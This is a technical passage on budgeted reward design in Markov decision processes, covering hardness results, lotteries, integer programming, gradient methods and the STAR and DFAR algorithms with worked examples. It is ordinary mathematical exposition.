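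Even a small map can have an enormous number of routes. With 31 crossings in a row and two roads from each to the next, there are 2^30 routes, more than a billion. If one road in each pair is fast and noisy and the other slow and quiet, deciding which quiet roads are worth the extra minutes is another knapsack problem for the designer.

Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that the problem is easy on a deterministic tree. Every path ends at a different leaf, and a tree has no more leaves than states, so the designer can check each leaf in turn. The problem becomes hard on a tree when chance spreads the agent over several branches that share one budget. If paths can meet and divide again, it is hard even without chance.

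### Hard only when the numbers are large

NP-hardness concerns exact solutions to the worst instances, and both reductions start from problems that are hard only when the numbers in them are large. Suppose the agent's costs at the n sites are whole numbers. Let best(i, x) be the highest sum of gains the designer can get from the first i sites with a budget of x. At site i she either keeps her money or spends c_i of it:

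```
best(i, x) = max( best(i − 1, x),  v_i + best(i − 1, x − c_i) )
```

She can choose the second option only if x is at least c_i. In the three-site example, best(2, 9) is 68 and best(2, 4) is 38, so best(3, 9) is the larger of 68 and 45 + 38, which is 83.

Filling in the table takes about n · B steps, which is quick for a budget of 9 or 9,000. But computer scientists measure the size of an input in digits, and a 30-digit budget, which fits on one line, would need a table with around 10^30 columns. Costs with many decimal places cause the same problem, because she has to scale them up to whole numbers. Computer scientists call such problems weakly NP-hard. The weight-constrained path problem is also weakly NP-hard, and a similar table solves it, with a row for each crossing and a column for each number of minutes left.

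A designer who can accept a slightly worse result can round the numbers and use a smaller table. She can get at least half of the best payoff without a table. She first discards any site that exceeds the budget by itself, then adds sites in order of gain per unit of budget until the next one no longer fits. She compares the chosen set with that next site alone and keeps whichever is worth more. The two together are always worth at least as much as the best plan, so the better one is worth at least half of it. In the example, they are worth 68 and 45, a total of 113, and the optimum is 83.

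So neither reduction rules out a fast algorithm that comes very close to the best payoff. Ben-Porat and colleagues found such an algorithm for trees with chance moves and another for deterministic problems.

### When many states can share a bonus

The problem can be harder to approximate on a graph that has both chance moves and merging paths. One bonus can then serve several states, as in the example where two starting states led to a common state z, and the designer has to decide which states should share a bonus.

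This resembles the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few elements as possible so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them. *Robust Reward Placement under Uncertainty* (2024) uses this problem to study a designer who places rewards without knowing which of several models is correct. The paper cites a 2014 result by Dinur and Steurer that hitting set is hard even to approximate. With m sets, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution less than about ln m times the smallest possible size.

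That result implies a limit on budgeted bonuses, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Suppose the agent starts in one of m homes, chosen uniformly at random, and can either stay there for a reward of 0 or visit a shop within reach for a reward of −1. The designer earns 1 from any visit. A bonus of 1 in a shop is enough to attract the agent from every home within reach of that shop. If k shops cover all the homes, a budget of k guarantees the designer a visit.

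Splitting the bonuses doesn't reduce the budget she needs. If she offers x inside a shop and the remaining 1 − x for setting out towards it, she has to offer the 1 − x separately at each home she wants to draw the agent from. With j homes, she spends x + j · (1 − x), which is never less than 1. She therefore spends at least 1 on every shop the agent visits, so the smallest budget that guarantees a visit is the size of the smallest hitting set.

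Suppose a fast algorithm could always match the best payoff for a budget of B by using bonuses totalling at most 1.1 · B, or even 10 · B. It would solve hitting set to within a factor of 1.1 or 10, which is NP-hard once there are enough homes. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for general graphs with a total-bonus budget can guarantee the best payoff by exceeding the budget by a fixed percentage. Ben-Porat and colleagues do prove such a guarantee for trees.

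The argument leaves open how much of the best payoff a designer can secure quickly without overspending. In the example with the shops she can do fairly well by repeatedly adding the shop that reaches the most new homes, which is known to achieve at least 63% of the best coverage. Several papers prove stronger hardness, but for other problems:

- Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat*, study a designer who cannot see the agent's actions, only the states that result. She subtracts what she pays from her payoff and has no overall cap. If her payments may depend only on the current step and its outcome, even an approximately optimal scheme is NP-hard to compute.
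- In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026), a single budget has to cover a sequence of agents whose pay depends on outcomes. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff unless P = NP, even if the agents are identical.
- *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) concerns an agent with present bias, which gives too much weight to immediate costs and may abandon a task halfway. The smallest budget that keeps it going is NP-hard to approximate within any factor.

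*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) proves that approximation is also hard for a designer who will accept any policy from an allowed set. None of these results applies directly to a designer who can reward visible actions, faces a fully rational agent and has a cap on the total bonuses she offers.

### Lotteries under an expected-payment budget

The knapsack problem would be easy if the designer could fund part of a site. She would fund sites in order of gain per unit of cost and spend what was left on a fraction of the next one. With a budget of 9, she would fund sites 1 and 2 in full and two fifths of site 3, for a total gain of 68 + 18 = 86. A fixed bonus scheme can't do this, because two fifths of a bonus does not produce two fifths of the compliance. But under an expected-payment budget, she can get the same result by choosing the bonus scheme at random.

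In the three-site example each bonus is paid a third of the time, so an expected-payment budget of 3 allows the same fixed schemes as a total-bonus budget of 9. The best fixed scheme still funds sites 2 and 3 and gives the designer gains that sum to 83. She can do better by drawing one of two schemes at random before the agent moves. With probability 3/5 she funds sites 1 and 2, at an expected payment of 7/3, and with probability 2/5 she funds all three, at an expected payment of 4. On average she pays 3/5 · 7/3 + 2/5 · 4 = 3, and the sum of her gains averages 3/5 · 68 + 2/5 · 113 = 86. Her expected payoff rises from 83/3 to 86/3, or about 28.7.

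The same method works in any Markov decision process where she can put bonuses on actions. If she always pays the gap, her expected payment is the sum of the gaps, each weighted by how often the agent takes the action. A lottery over policies averages their occupancy measures, so she can choose the average m directly:

```
maximise    Σ g(s, a) · m(s, a)
subject to  Σ gap(s, a) · m(s, a) ≤ B
            m satisfies the balance equations for occupancy measures
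            m(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a
```

The sums run over all states and actions. The gaps are known numbers, so this is a linear program. Shared states cause no difficulty, because bonuses equal to the gaps already keep the expected total bonus as low as possible.

The program derived from the bonus problem is a standard constrained Markov decision process, in which a planner maximises one reward while keeping the expected total of some cost within a limit. Linear programming finds the best randomised policy for such a problem in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, as Feinberg proved in 2000. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) summarises both results.

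Knapsack again provides a short proof. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the agent in a single state for n steps, and at step i the agent either takes item i or does nothing. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a chain of states, with values and weights scaled to offset the discounting, much as Zhang and Parkes did. The first paper limits the cost at every moment, and the second limits it with a given probability. Because a deterministic policy on a deterministic chain produces only one run, both limits here amount to the knapsack's capacity.

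Two schemes are enough for the lottery, because the budget adds only one constraint to the balance equations. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives the corresponding result that a planner who must reach certain states under a constraint always has an optimal policy that mixes two deterministic ones. The designer can find her two policies by solving an ordinary Markov decision process with reward g − λ · gap, where λ is the price she puts on each unit of payment. In the example the right price is 9. Site 1 is then worth 30 − 27 = 3 to her, site 2 is worth 38 − 36 = 2, and site 3 is worth 0, so she is indifferent about funding site 3 and can use it to bring the average payment to 3.

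The lottery works only if the agent sees the result of the draw before it acts. If it knew only the probabilities, it would value the bonus at site 3 at 2/5 · 5 = 2, less than its cost of 5, and would refuse. The agent must also act on the current draw rather than wait for a better one, which follows from the assumption of myopic rationality. And the designer has to accept that she will sometimes exceed her budget, since the more generous scheme has an expected payment of 4. A firm with thousands of similar customers can accept this because it can offer one scheme to 60% of them and the other to 40%, but a defender with a fixed number of decoys can't. When every announced scheme must satisfy a total-bonus budget, a lottery only averages the payoffs of schemes the designer could have chosen directly, so the best fixed scheme does at least as well.

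A designer who has an expected-payment budget but can't use a lottery, perhaps because all customers must get the same offer, again faces an NP-hard problem. For a process with a fixed number of steps, however, McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy whose payoff is within any chosen distance of the best, without exceeding the limit on expected cost. If the cost of each action is its gap, she can induce the resulting policy within her budget, on general graphs as well as trees. The policy may depend on past events as well as the current state, so her bonuses would have to as well. The bound on the running time is polynomial, but it grows with the seventh power of the number of steps and the fifth power of the number of states.

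## Exact solution by integer programming, and heuristics for larger problems

NP-hardness rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but a designer only has to solve her own. If it isn't too large, she can often find the best bonus scheme with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can solve these programs to proven optimality, though it is hard to predict how long they will take. Before she can use a solver, she has to remove the agent's choice of a best response, which is an optimisation problem nested inside her own.

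### Replacing the agent's problem by its optimality conditions

For a fixed bonus scheme b, the agent's problem is a linear program over occupancy measures. It maximises the sum of (r(s, a) + b(s, a)) · m(s, a), subject to the balance equations and m ≥ 0. To test whether a given m is optimal, introduce one number ν(s) for each state and define:

```
slack(s, a) = ν(s) − r(s, a) − b(s, a) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ν(s′)
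```

Multiplying each balance equation by ν(s) and adding them all up gives:

```
Σ (r(s, a) + b(s, a)) · m(s, a)  =  Σ ρ(s) · ν(s)  −  Σ slack(s, a) · m(s, a)
```

If no slack is negative, the agent's payoff on the left is at most Σ ρ(s) · ν(s), with equality exactly when every product slack(s, a) · m(s, a) is zero. The agent's best values, with the bonuses included, are always a suitable ν. So m is a best response if and only if it satisfies the balance equations and some ν makes every slack non-negative and every product zero. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions of the agent's program. When ν(s) is the agent's best value, slack(s, a) is the gap of action a in state s with the bonuses included, so the conditions require the agent to take only actions whose gap is zero.

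Wu and colleagues put these conditions in place of the agent's optimisation, which leaves a single program with unknowns b, m and ν. Only the products are nonlinear. To remove them, the designer adds a binary variable z(s, a), equal to 0 or 1, for each pair of state and action, and two large constants M and N:

```
m(s, a)     ≤ M · z(s, a)
slack(s, a) ≤ N · (1 − z(s, a))
```

The agent may take action a in state s only when z(s, a) is 1, and the action's slack must then be zero. When z(s, a) is 0, the slack can be anything up to N. A problem with 50 states and two actions needs 100 binary variables, and a 10 × 10 grid with four moves needs 400.

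The three-site example needs six binary variables, one for complying and one for refusing at each site. The complying variable is 1 if the designer funds the site and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 9, the designer does not fund site 1 but funds sites 2 and 3, where zero slack requires bonuses of 4 and 5.

A total-bonus budget is a linear constraint. Under an expected-payment budget, the payment is a sum of products b(s, a) · m(s, a), but for a best response it equals Σ ρ(s) · ν(s) − Σ r(s, a) · m(s, a), which is linear. With this budget, the designer should also require the binary variables in each state to add up to 1. Otherwise the program can return a solution in which an indifferent agent complies at site 3 exactly two fifths of the time. The designer would then get the lottery's payoff without using a lottery, but only if the agent happened to randomise in those proportions.

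### Choosing the constants

M must be at least as large as any occupancy the agent could have. Discounted occupancies add up to 1/(1 − γ), so M = 1/(1 − γ) is always valid. The designer can find the smallest valid M for a particular action by giving the agent a reward of 1 for that action alone and solving the resulting Markov decision process.

N must be at least as large as any slack in a solution she wants to keep. Under a total-bonus budget of B, bonuses can raise the agent's value in a state by at most B/(1 − γ), and they never lower the value of an action. So gap(s, a) + B/(1 − γ) is a valid constant for each action. If the agent can collect each bonus only once, gap(s, a) + B is enough. In the three-site example, she has no reason to reward refusing, so the slack of complying never exceeds the agent's cost. She can therefore use the costs, 3, 4 and 5, as the constants.

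A constant that is too small removes good schemes without any warning. Suppose she sets N to 2 for complying at all three sites. At a site she doesn't fund, the slack is the cost minus the bonus, so she now has to offer a bonus of at least 1, 2 or 3 there, depending on the site, even though it gains her nothing. Funding any two sites then exceeds the budget of 9. The program returns a total gain of 45, from site 3 alone, when the true optimum is 83.

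The harm from a constant that is too large comes from how solvers work. A solver first lets each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program whose optimum is an upper bound. With M = 1/3, the chance of reaching each site, and N equal to the costs, the bound in the example is 86. The solver then splits the problem by whether site 3 is funded. The best sum is 68 without site 3, and the bound is 84.5 with it. Splitting the case with site 3 by whether site 2 is funded gives 75 without site 2 and 83 with it. No remaining case can beat 83, so the solver stops.

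With N = 100, the first bound is 112.1, barely below 113, the combined value of all three sites. Bounds this loose rule out very few cases, so the solver has to split many more of them on a large problem.

Very large constants can also produce false solutions. Solvers work with limited precision and may accept 0.99999 as 1. If N is a million, a binary variable of 0.99999 allows a slack of 10. The solver could then report that the agent complies at all three sites with no bonuses. The designer can catch this error by computing the agent's best response to the reported bonuses. That check won't reveal a constant that is too small, because the reported scheme does work. To detect that problem, she has to solve the program again with a larger constant.

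### The program of Zhang and Parkes

Zhang and Parkes had formulated a mixed-integer program in 2008 that uses policies directly instead of occupancy measures. Their binary variable X(s, a) is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s, and exactly one action per state has the value 1. For the agent's value V and Q-function Q, bonuses included, the constraints are:

```
V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)                          for every state s and action a
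V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + N · (1 − X(s, a))      for every state s and action a
```

The two constraints make V(s) equal to Q(s, a) for the chosen action, so no other action can be better. A second set of value equations tracks the designer's reward under the same policy, and a third tracks the bonuses, which she caps at the start state. N is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest possible values. If the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bonus in a state is at most 1 and γ is 0.9, then N is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. An optional constraint makes the chosen action better than every other by at least a small amount, so the agent is never indifferent.

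Zhang and Parkes tested the program on a simulated child who walks home from school across a grid and can move in four directions or stay put. The child enjoys the park, dislikes the road and has a discount factor of 0.7. By default, the child might go to the park and stay there. The parents want the child to come home, preferably without stopping at the park. Zhang and Parkes randomly generated three kinds of instance: one with the same reward on every stretch of road, one with varying road rewards and one with random rewards everywhere. They set the budget so that it was usually enough to bring the child home by way of the park but rarely enough to bring the child straight home.

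On a Pentium IV with 2 GB of memory, CPLEX solved problems with 16 states in about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states in 4 to 7 minutes. The time roughly doubled with each added state, so the growth looked exponential. The solver still did far better than a full search, which would have to check 5^20 policies, about 95 trillion, for 20 states and five actions. For agents with unknown rewards, Zhang and Parkes derived the constants from a reward bound twice as high as any reward in the domain, and they expected a tighter bound to speed up the solver.

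Computers and solvers have improved greatly since then. Wu and colleagues used Gurobi on a laptop with 8 GB of memory to solve their programs for a 6 × 6 and a 10 × 10 grid. Their reported running times are for a harder variant that also guards against misread bonuses. The larger grid has 4^100 deterministic policies, but the designer can place bonuses at only three states, whereas the parents can reward every state.

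### Gradient methods

For larger problems, researchers often try to improve the bonuses in small steps, following the gradient, the direction in which the designer's payoff rises fastest. With a fully rational agent this fails because her payoff rises only in jumps. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, deal with this by smoothing the agent's behaviour. Their agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(k · Q(s, a)), where a larger k means a sharper preference for the best action. At site 3, where complying costs 5, the probability of compliance under a bonus of b is:

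```
1 / (1 + exp(−k · (b − 5)))
```

With k = 1, the agent complies 27% of the time for a bonus of 4 and 50% of the time for a bonus of 5, so a slightly larger bonus always helps a little. The algorithm predicts the agent's reaction by repeatedly updating its Q-values, calculates how those values change with the bonuses, and then adjusts the bonuses. It can also adjust the transition probabilities. In slides on this work, Chen and colleagues say that a small k makes the problem smoother and more stable, while a large k brings it closer to the designer's real objective. They therefore start with a small k and raise it as they go. Under certain conditions on the smoothing, they prove that the shortfall in the smoothed payoff after T updates is at most proportional to 1/√T. They tested the method on the design of taxes in a macroeconomic model.

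Smoothing can change which scheme is best. When a bonus exactly equals the agent's cost, a smoothed agent complies only half the time, however large k is. Funding sites 2 and 3 with a budget of 9 then yields a sum of 41.5 instead of 83. With k = 10, the best smoothed scheme funds sites 1 and 3 with a little to spare, for a sum of about 74.5. A gradient method may not find this scheme. If it starts from bonuses of 4, 5 and 0, which already give a sum of about 68, it stays there because moving a little money to site 3 has practically no effect on compliance at that site.

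Most guarantees for gradient methods only ensure convergence to a stationary point, where no small change helps. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that its algorithm converges to a stationary point, but this may not be the best one. The paper gives an example with two agents and two incentives that has four stationary points.

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) calculates the gradient for agents whose policies have many parameters, such as neural networks. At the agent's optimum, the gradient of its payoff is zero. If the designer changes the reward slightly, that gradient is no longer zero, and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) shows how far the policy parameters must move to make it zero again. In practice, the algorithm trains the agent for a limited number of steps between reward changes.

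The convergence proof assumes that the agent has a single optimal set of parameters, that the Hessian is safely invertible, and that the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition holds, which ensures that the agent's payoff has no flat spots away from its optimum. Given these assumptions and exact derivatives, the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T, so the method approaches a stationary point. Budgeted bonuses fit these assumptions badly, because the bonuses that use the least budget usually leave the agent indifferent between several policies.

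Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that walked, opened doors and pressed buttons, and reported needing up to 63% fewer samples. These environments are much larger than a 10 × 10 grid, but the task was to learn a reward function from simulated human preferences. There was no budget, and no bonuses were needed to outweigh a reward the robots already had.

Work from 2026 has relaxed several of the assumptions:

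- Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, allow the agent to have many optimal policies. They evaluate the designer's choice by the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns, and find a stationary point of that objective. The cost is high: making the agent's response twice as accurate multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 64.
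- *A Regularized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the agent and the designer together, without training the agent to high precision before each change. It gradually adjusts the smoothing so that the smoothed problem approaches the original one.
- *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) works in continuous spaces without Hessians. Halving the error multiplies its bound on the number of samples by about 4, compared with about 8 for an earlier method of the same kind.
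- Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, replace the single agent with two competing ones, also without second derivatives.

These are advances in speed and generality, and the guarantees still concern stationary points.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, apply a gradient method directly to a budgeted problem. They first improve the attacker's policy from the defender's point of view, as if she controlled the attacker. They then use a form of inverse reinforcement learning to search for the decoy values within her budget that bring the attacker's behaviour closest to that policy, and they repeat the two steps. A penalty that grows steeply near the budget keeps the total of the decoy values below it, so the method always leaves a little of the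 budget unused.

On a 6 × 6 grid with two decoys and a budget of 4, the method gave the defender a payoff of 0.388, up from almost nothing without decoys. This run took 22.5 seconds, and one on a 10 × 10 grid took 186 seconds. Different starting policies led to similar payoffs. The decoys' positions mattered much more, since moving both decoys raised the payoff to 0.699. But the method takes the positions as given, and Ma and colleagues note that choosing them too would make the problem combinatorial.

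Wu and colleagues later used a 6 × 6 grid with the same start, decoy positions, budget and random movement, and their integer program gave a payoff of 0.433. The heuristic may explain only part of the difference, because the earlier grid also had sensors that stopped the attacker, and Wu and colleagues don't describe any sensors.

### When an exact solution is practical

The published results suggest trying integer programming first for problems with up to a few dozen states, or around a hundred if only a few of them can receive a bonus. The number of states is only a rough guide, because in the tests by Wu and colleagues some steps took longer on the smaller grid than on the larger one.

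The designer can often shrink the program before solving it. If an action's gap exceeds B/(1 − γ), no scheme within a total-bonus budget of B can make the agent take that action, so she can set its binary variable to 0. When the agent can collect each bonus only once, she can do the same for any action whose gap exceeds B. In the three-site example with a budget of 4.5, she can rule out site 3 this way.

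An exact solver is also useful when it runs out of time, because it keeps the best scheme found so far and an upper bound on what any scheme could achieve. In the example, a designer who stopped after the first split would have a scheme worth 68 and a bound of 84.5, so she would know her scheme achieved at least 80% of the optimum. A gradient method provides no such bound. Ma and colleagues suggest starting it from several policies and comparing the results with what the designer would get if she controlled the agent completely, but that value can be far above anything her budget allows.

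If the problem is too large for a solver or has continuous states, a gradient method may be the only practical choice. If the designer can still list the states, she can improve the method's result by taking the agent's most likely action in each state as a target policy and computing the minimal bonus scheme for it with the linear program described earlier. This shows whether a rational agent would follow that policy within her budget, and how much of the budget is left for other states.

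## Algorithms with guarantees for trees and deterministic problems

An integer program can take exponentially long to solve, and a gradient method can stop far from the best bonus scheme. Ben-Porat and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid both problems in restricted environments. STAR (Stochastic Trees principal-Agent Reward shaping) allows random transitions but requires the states to form a tree. In DFAR (Deterministic Finite horizon principal-Agent Reward shaping), paths can meet and divide again, but every action must have a deterministic outcome. The design problem is NP-hard in both settings, so the algorithms round some of the numbers, and as a result the designer needs a little extra budget or gets a slightly lower payoff.

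### STAR: random moves on a tree

In a tree, every state except the root has exactly one parent, the state that leads to it. The agent's action affects which child comes next, but the same action can still lead to different children by chance. Ben-Porat and colleagues mention supply chains as an example, where the raw materials purchased determine the choices available to the manufacturer and then to the distributor.

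The designer has to divide her budget among the branches before she knows which one the agent will enter. STAR does this with a table. The entry U(s, x) is the highest payoff she can get from state s onwards if the bonuses in s and below it total at most x. The budget levels x are the multiples of a grid step ε. To fill in the table, she proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the agent's default values and the gap of every action. Let charge(s, a) be the gap rounded up to a multiple of ε.
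2. Set U(s, x) to 0 at every leaf, for every x.
3. Take a state s whose children all have their entries. For each action a and level x, find the best way to split x among the children s_1, …, s_k.
4. Choose the best action for each level x, after subtracting its charge.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the root has its entries.

Steps 3 and 4 use these formulas:

```
split(s, a, x) = max Σ P(s_j | s, a) · U(s_j, y_j)
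                 over shares with y_1 + … + y_k ≤ x

U(s, x) = max over a of [ g(s, a) + split(s, a, x − charge(s, a)) ]
          over actions with charge(s, a) ≤ x
```

Trying every possible split would take too long if a state has many children, so STAR adds the children one at a time. Let T_j(x) be the best result from the first j children with a budget of x, starting from T_0(x) = 0. Then:

```
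T_j(x) = max over y ≤ x of [ T_{j−1}(x − y) + P(s_j | s, a) · U(s_j, y) ]
```

The last of these, T_k(x), is the split she needs.

The designer reads off the bonuses from the root down, starting with her whole budget. At each node, she looks up the action that gave the maximum, offers its exact gap as a bonus, and passes each child the share recorded in the split. She uses the rounded charge only to track the budget.

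The paper's explanation and proof round the gap up, but its pseudocode for extracting the bonuses takes the largest grid level below the gap. A designer who rounded down could commit more than her budget. In the three-site example, with a grid of 2, she would count the gaps of 3, 4 and 5 as at most 2, 4 and 4. With a budget of 10, she would then fund all three sites, which need 12 in total.

### Pricing each state separately

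Step 1 can compute all the gaps before the designer places any bonuses, because gap bonuses don't change any state's value to the agent.

The four-path example shows this once s4 has two copies, one below s1 and one below s2, which makes the graph a tree. With a grid of 1, U(s1, x) is 0 at budget 0 and 1.5 at budget 1, where the designer pays for the move to s3. U(s2, x) is 0 at budget 0 and 2 at budget 1, where she pays for the move to s5. Going right at s0 has a charge of 1, so with a budget of 2 she compares:

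```
left:   2 + U(s1, 2)      =  2 + 1.5  =  3.5
right:  3 + U(s2, 2 − 1)  =  3 + 2    =  5
```

Making the agent go right uses 1 unit of her budget, whether or not she also adds a bonus for the move to s5. If the bonus at s2 made s2 more attractive to the agent, this amount would depend on the bonus she had placed there. She would then need a separate table entry for every value s2 could have for the agent, as well as for every budget level.

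### The three-site example on two grids

In the three-site example, the root has a single action, which has a gap of 0 and leads to each site with probability 1/3. The designer's budget is 9.

| Site | Gap | Charge on a grid of 1 | Charge on a grid of 2 | Designer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 38 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 45 |

With a grid step of 1, every gap is a multiple of the step, so rounding introduces no error. Splitting the budget at the root uses the same knapsack table, with every gain multiplied by 1/3. The resulting split funds sites 2 and 3, for an expected payoff of 83/3.

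On a grid of 2, sites 2 and 3 have a combined charge of 10. The highest level within a budget of 9 is 8, which covers sites 1 and 2, so the payoff falls to 68/3. If the designer extends the table to 10, STAR finds sites 2 and 3 again. The bonuses are then the exact gaps, 4 and 5, which total 9 and fit within her real budget. A designer with a strict limit can therefore run STAR with a somewhat higher nominal budget and check whether the exact bonuses fit within the real one.

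### What STAR guarantees

Rounding up wastes less than ε in each state that receives a bonus, and there are at most |S| such states. If the designer adds ε · |S| to her budget, the best scheme for B still fits after rounding, so STAR finds a scheme at least as good. Setting ε = α · B/|S| makes the enlarged budget B(1 + α). Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that STAR then matches the optimum for B in time

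```
O( |A| · |S| · k · (|S|/α)³ )
```

where k is the largest number of children of any state. This running time is polynomial in 1/α as well as in the size of the tree, and it doesn't depend on how many digits the budget has.

The extra budget in the guarantee is usually more than the designer needs. For example, the three-site tree has ten states (the root, three sites and six leaves), so with a grid of 2 the formula gives a budget of 9 + 2 · 10 = 29. But only the three sites involve a choice, and a nominal budget of 10 was enough.

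The bound on the running time is also loose. It assumes that STAR recomputes the split for every budget level, but a single run of the T_j recursion up to the highest level also gives the answer for all the lower ones. This reduces the cube in the bound to a square. The factor k disappears too, because a tree with |S| states has only |S| − 1 parent-child links. For a binary tree with 1,000 states, two actions and α = 0.1, the published bound is about 4 · 10^15 steps, which is too many for an ordinary computer, while the shorter calculation takes a manageable 2 · 10^11 or so.

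If the designer can't exceed the budget B, STAR gives her at least the best payoff for a budget of B − ε · |S|. That can be much less than the best payoff for B, because her payoff rises in jumps as the budget grows.

Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider an agent that will sacrifice up to δ of its own payoff to benefit the designer. The designer can then round each bonus down and stay within B, because with ε = δ/|S| the amounts lost to rounding total at most δ.

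### DFAR: merging paths without chance

STAR can't handle a state with two parents. Each parent would pass it a separate share of the budget, and the two shares could lead to different bonuses on the same action. Making one copy of the state for each path to it, as with s4 above, restores the tree, but the last of the 31 crossings on the earlier map would need over a billion copies.

Without chance moves, the designer can avoid budgeting for individual states. A budget of B is enough for a path exactly when the path costs the agent at most B compared with its default. DFAR therefore ignores the budget at first and records what each path is worth to the two parties. It starts with the terminal states and works backwards:

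1. Give every terminal state the list {(0, 0)}. The first number in a pair is the agent's total from that state onwards, and the second is the designer's.
2. Take a state whose successors all have their lists. For each action, add its rewards (r, g) to every pair in the list of the state it leads to, and collect the results.
3. Remove every dominated pair, meaning a pair for which another in the list is at least as good for both parties and better for one.
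4. At the start state, discard pairs whose agent value is below V*(s0) − B, and choose the highest designer value among the rest.
5. Trace the path that produced this pair, and offer the gap of each action along it.

Removing dominated pairs is safe because a path can always switch to the better continuation. The switch lowers neither party's total, so the new path needs no more budget and is at least as good for the designer.

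In the four-path example, s3, s4 and s5 each start with (0, 0). At s1 the pairs are (2, 1.5) for the move to s3 and (3, 0) for the move to s4. At s2 they are (3, 0) for the move to s4 and (2, 2) for the move to s5. Neither list has a dominated pair. At s0, going left adds (5, 2) and going right adds (4, 3), which gives (7, 3.5), (8, 2), (7, 3) and (6, 5). DFAR removes (7, 3), because (7, 3.5) gives the agent the same and the designer more. The agent's default value is 8, so the remaining pairs answer the question for every budget:

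| Budget | Lowest agent value allowed | Chosen pair | Bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | (8, 2) | none |
| 1 | 7 | (7, 3.5) | 1 for going left at s1 |
| 2 | 6 | (6, 5) | 1 for going right at s0 and 1 for going right at s2 |

A designer who is still negotiating her budget can run DFAR once and see what each extra unit would bring her.

### Rounding in DFAR

The lists can become very long. On the map with 31 crossings, suppose that choosing the quiet road after crossing i adds 2^i minutes to the driver's trip and reduces the designer's noise total by 2^i units. Every combination of roads then gives a different total, and no combination dominates another, so the last list has 2^30 pairs.

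If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are multiples of ε, the agent's total over H steps can take at most H/ε + 1 values. Only one pair per value can survive, so with 30 steps and ε = 0.01 no list has more than 3,001 pairs. In this case DFAR finds the exact optimum. On a graph without cycles its running time is:

```
O( |S| · |A| · (H/ε) · log(|A| · H/ε) )
```

The logarithm comes from sorting the pairs to find the dominated ones.

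For other rewards, the designer rounds both parties' rewards to the grid before she runs DFAR. Rounding shifts each reward by at most ε, so it shifts the total over a path of at most H steps by at most H · ε. Ben-Porat and colleagues state that with a budget of B + H · ε, she gets at least the best payoff possible with a budget of B, minus H · ε.

They don't specify how to round, and rounding every reward down can break this guarantee. Take a single move with three options, a budget of 0.05 and a grid of 0.1:

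| Option | Agent's reward | Rounded down | Designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best scheme offers a bonus of 0.05 for option 2 and gets the designer 0.5. Under the guarantee, DFAR with a budget of 0.15 should get the designer at least 0.4. After rounding, option 3 appears to be only 0.1 worse for the agent than option 1, so DFAR chooses option 3 and offers a bonus of 0.1. Option 3 is actually 0.19 worse, so the agent stays with option 1 and the designer gets nothing. A bonus large enough to close that gap would exceed the budget of 0.15.

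The designer can avoid needing extra budget by rounding down only her own rewards and leaving the agent's exact. For each state and each possible total of her rounded rewards, she keeps the path with the highest agent value. The lists are as short as before, and her payoff is still within H · ε of the best. The test in step 4 now uses the agent's true values, so the bonuses total at most B.

The same idea works on trees. For each state and each payoff level, the designer records the smallest total bonus that achieves that level. She rounds payoffs down to the grid whenever she adds a child or an action's own reward. She stays within the budget B and loses at most H · (k + 1) · ε in payoff.

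### Cycles and bonuses that depend on time

DFAR needs a graph without cycles, because it can only process a state after all its successors. If the agent can return to a state, the designer first has to make a separate copy of each state for each time step, as described earlier, which multiplies the running time by another factor of H.

The resulting bonuses depend on the time step. A driver might earn a coupon for turning left at a junction on the third step but nothing for the same turn on the fifth. The designer must be able to announce and track such offers.

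Copying also changes what the budget measures. Suppose an agent stays in one state for three steps. At each step it can rest for a reward of 1 or work for a reward of 0, and the designer earns 1 whenever it works. DFAR treats the steps as three separate states with a gap of 1 each, so a budget of 1 induces only one step of work. A standing bonus of 1 for working would make the agent indifferent at every step and so induce all three steps of work, yet it would use only 1 unit of a budget that limits the total bonus offered. In the copied graph each repetition has its own bonus, so the cap applies in effect to the bonuses that the agent collects. That suits a firm that pays for every completed task. A designer whose cap covers standing offers can do much better than DFAR's solution, three times better in this example.

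### Simulations

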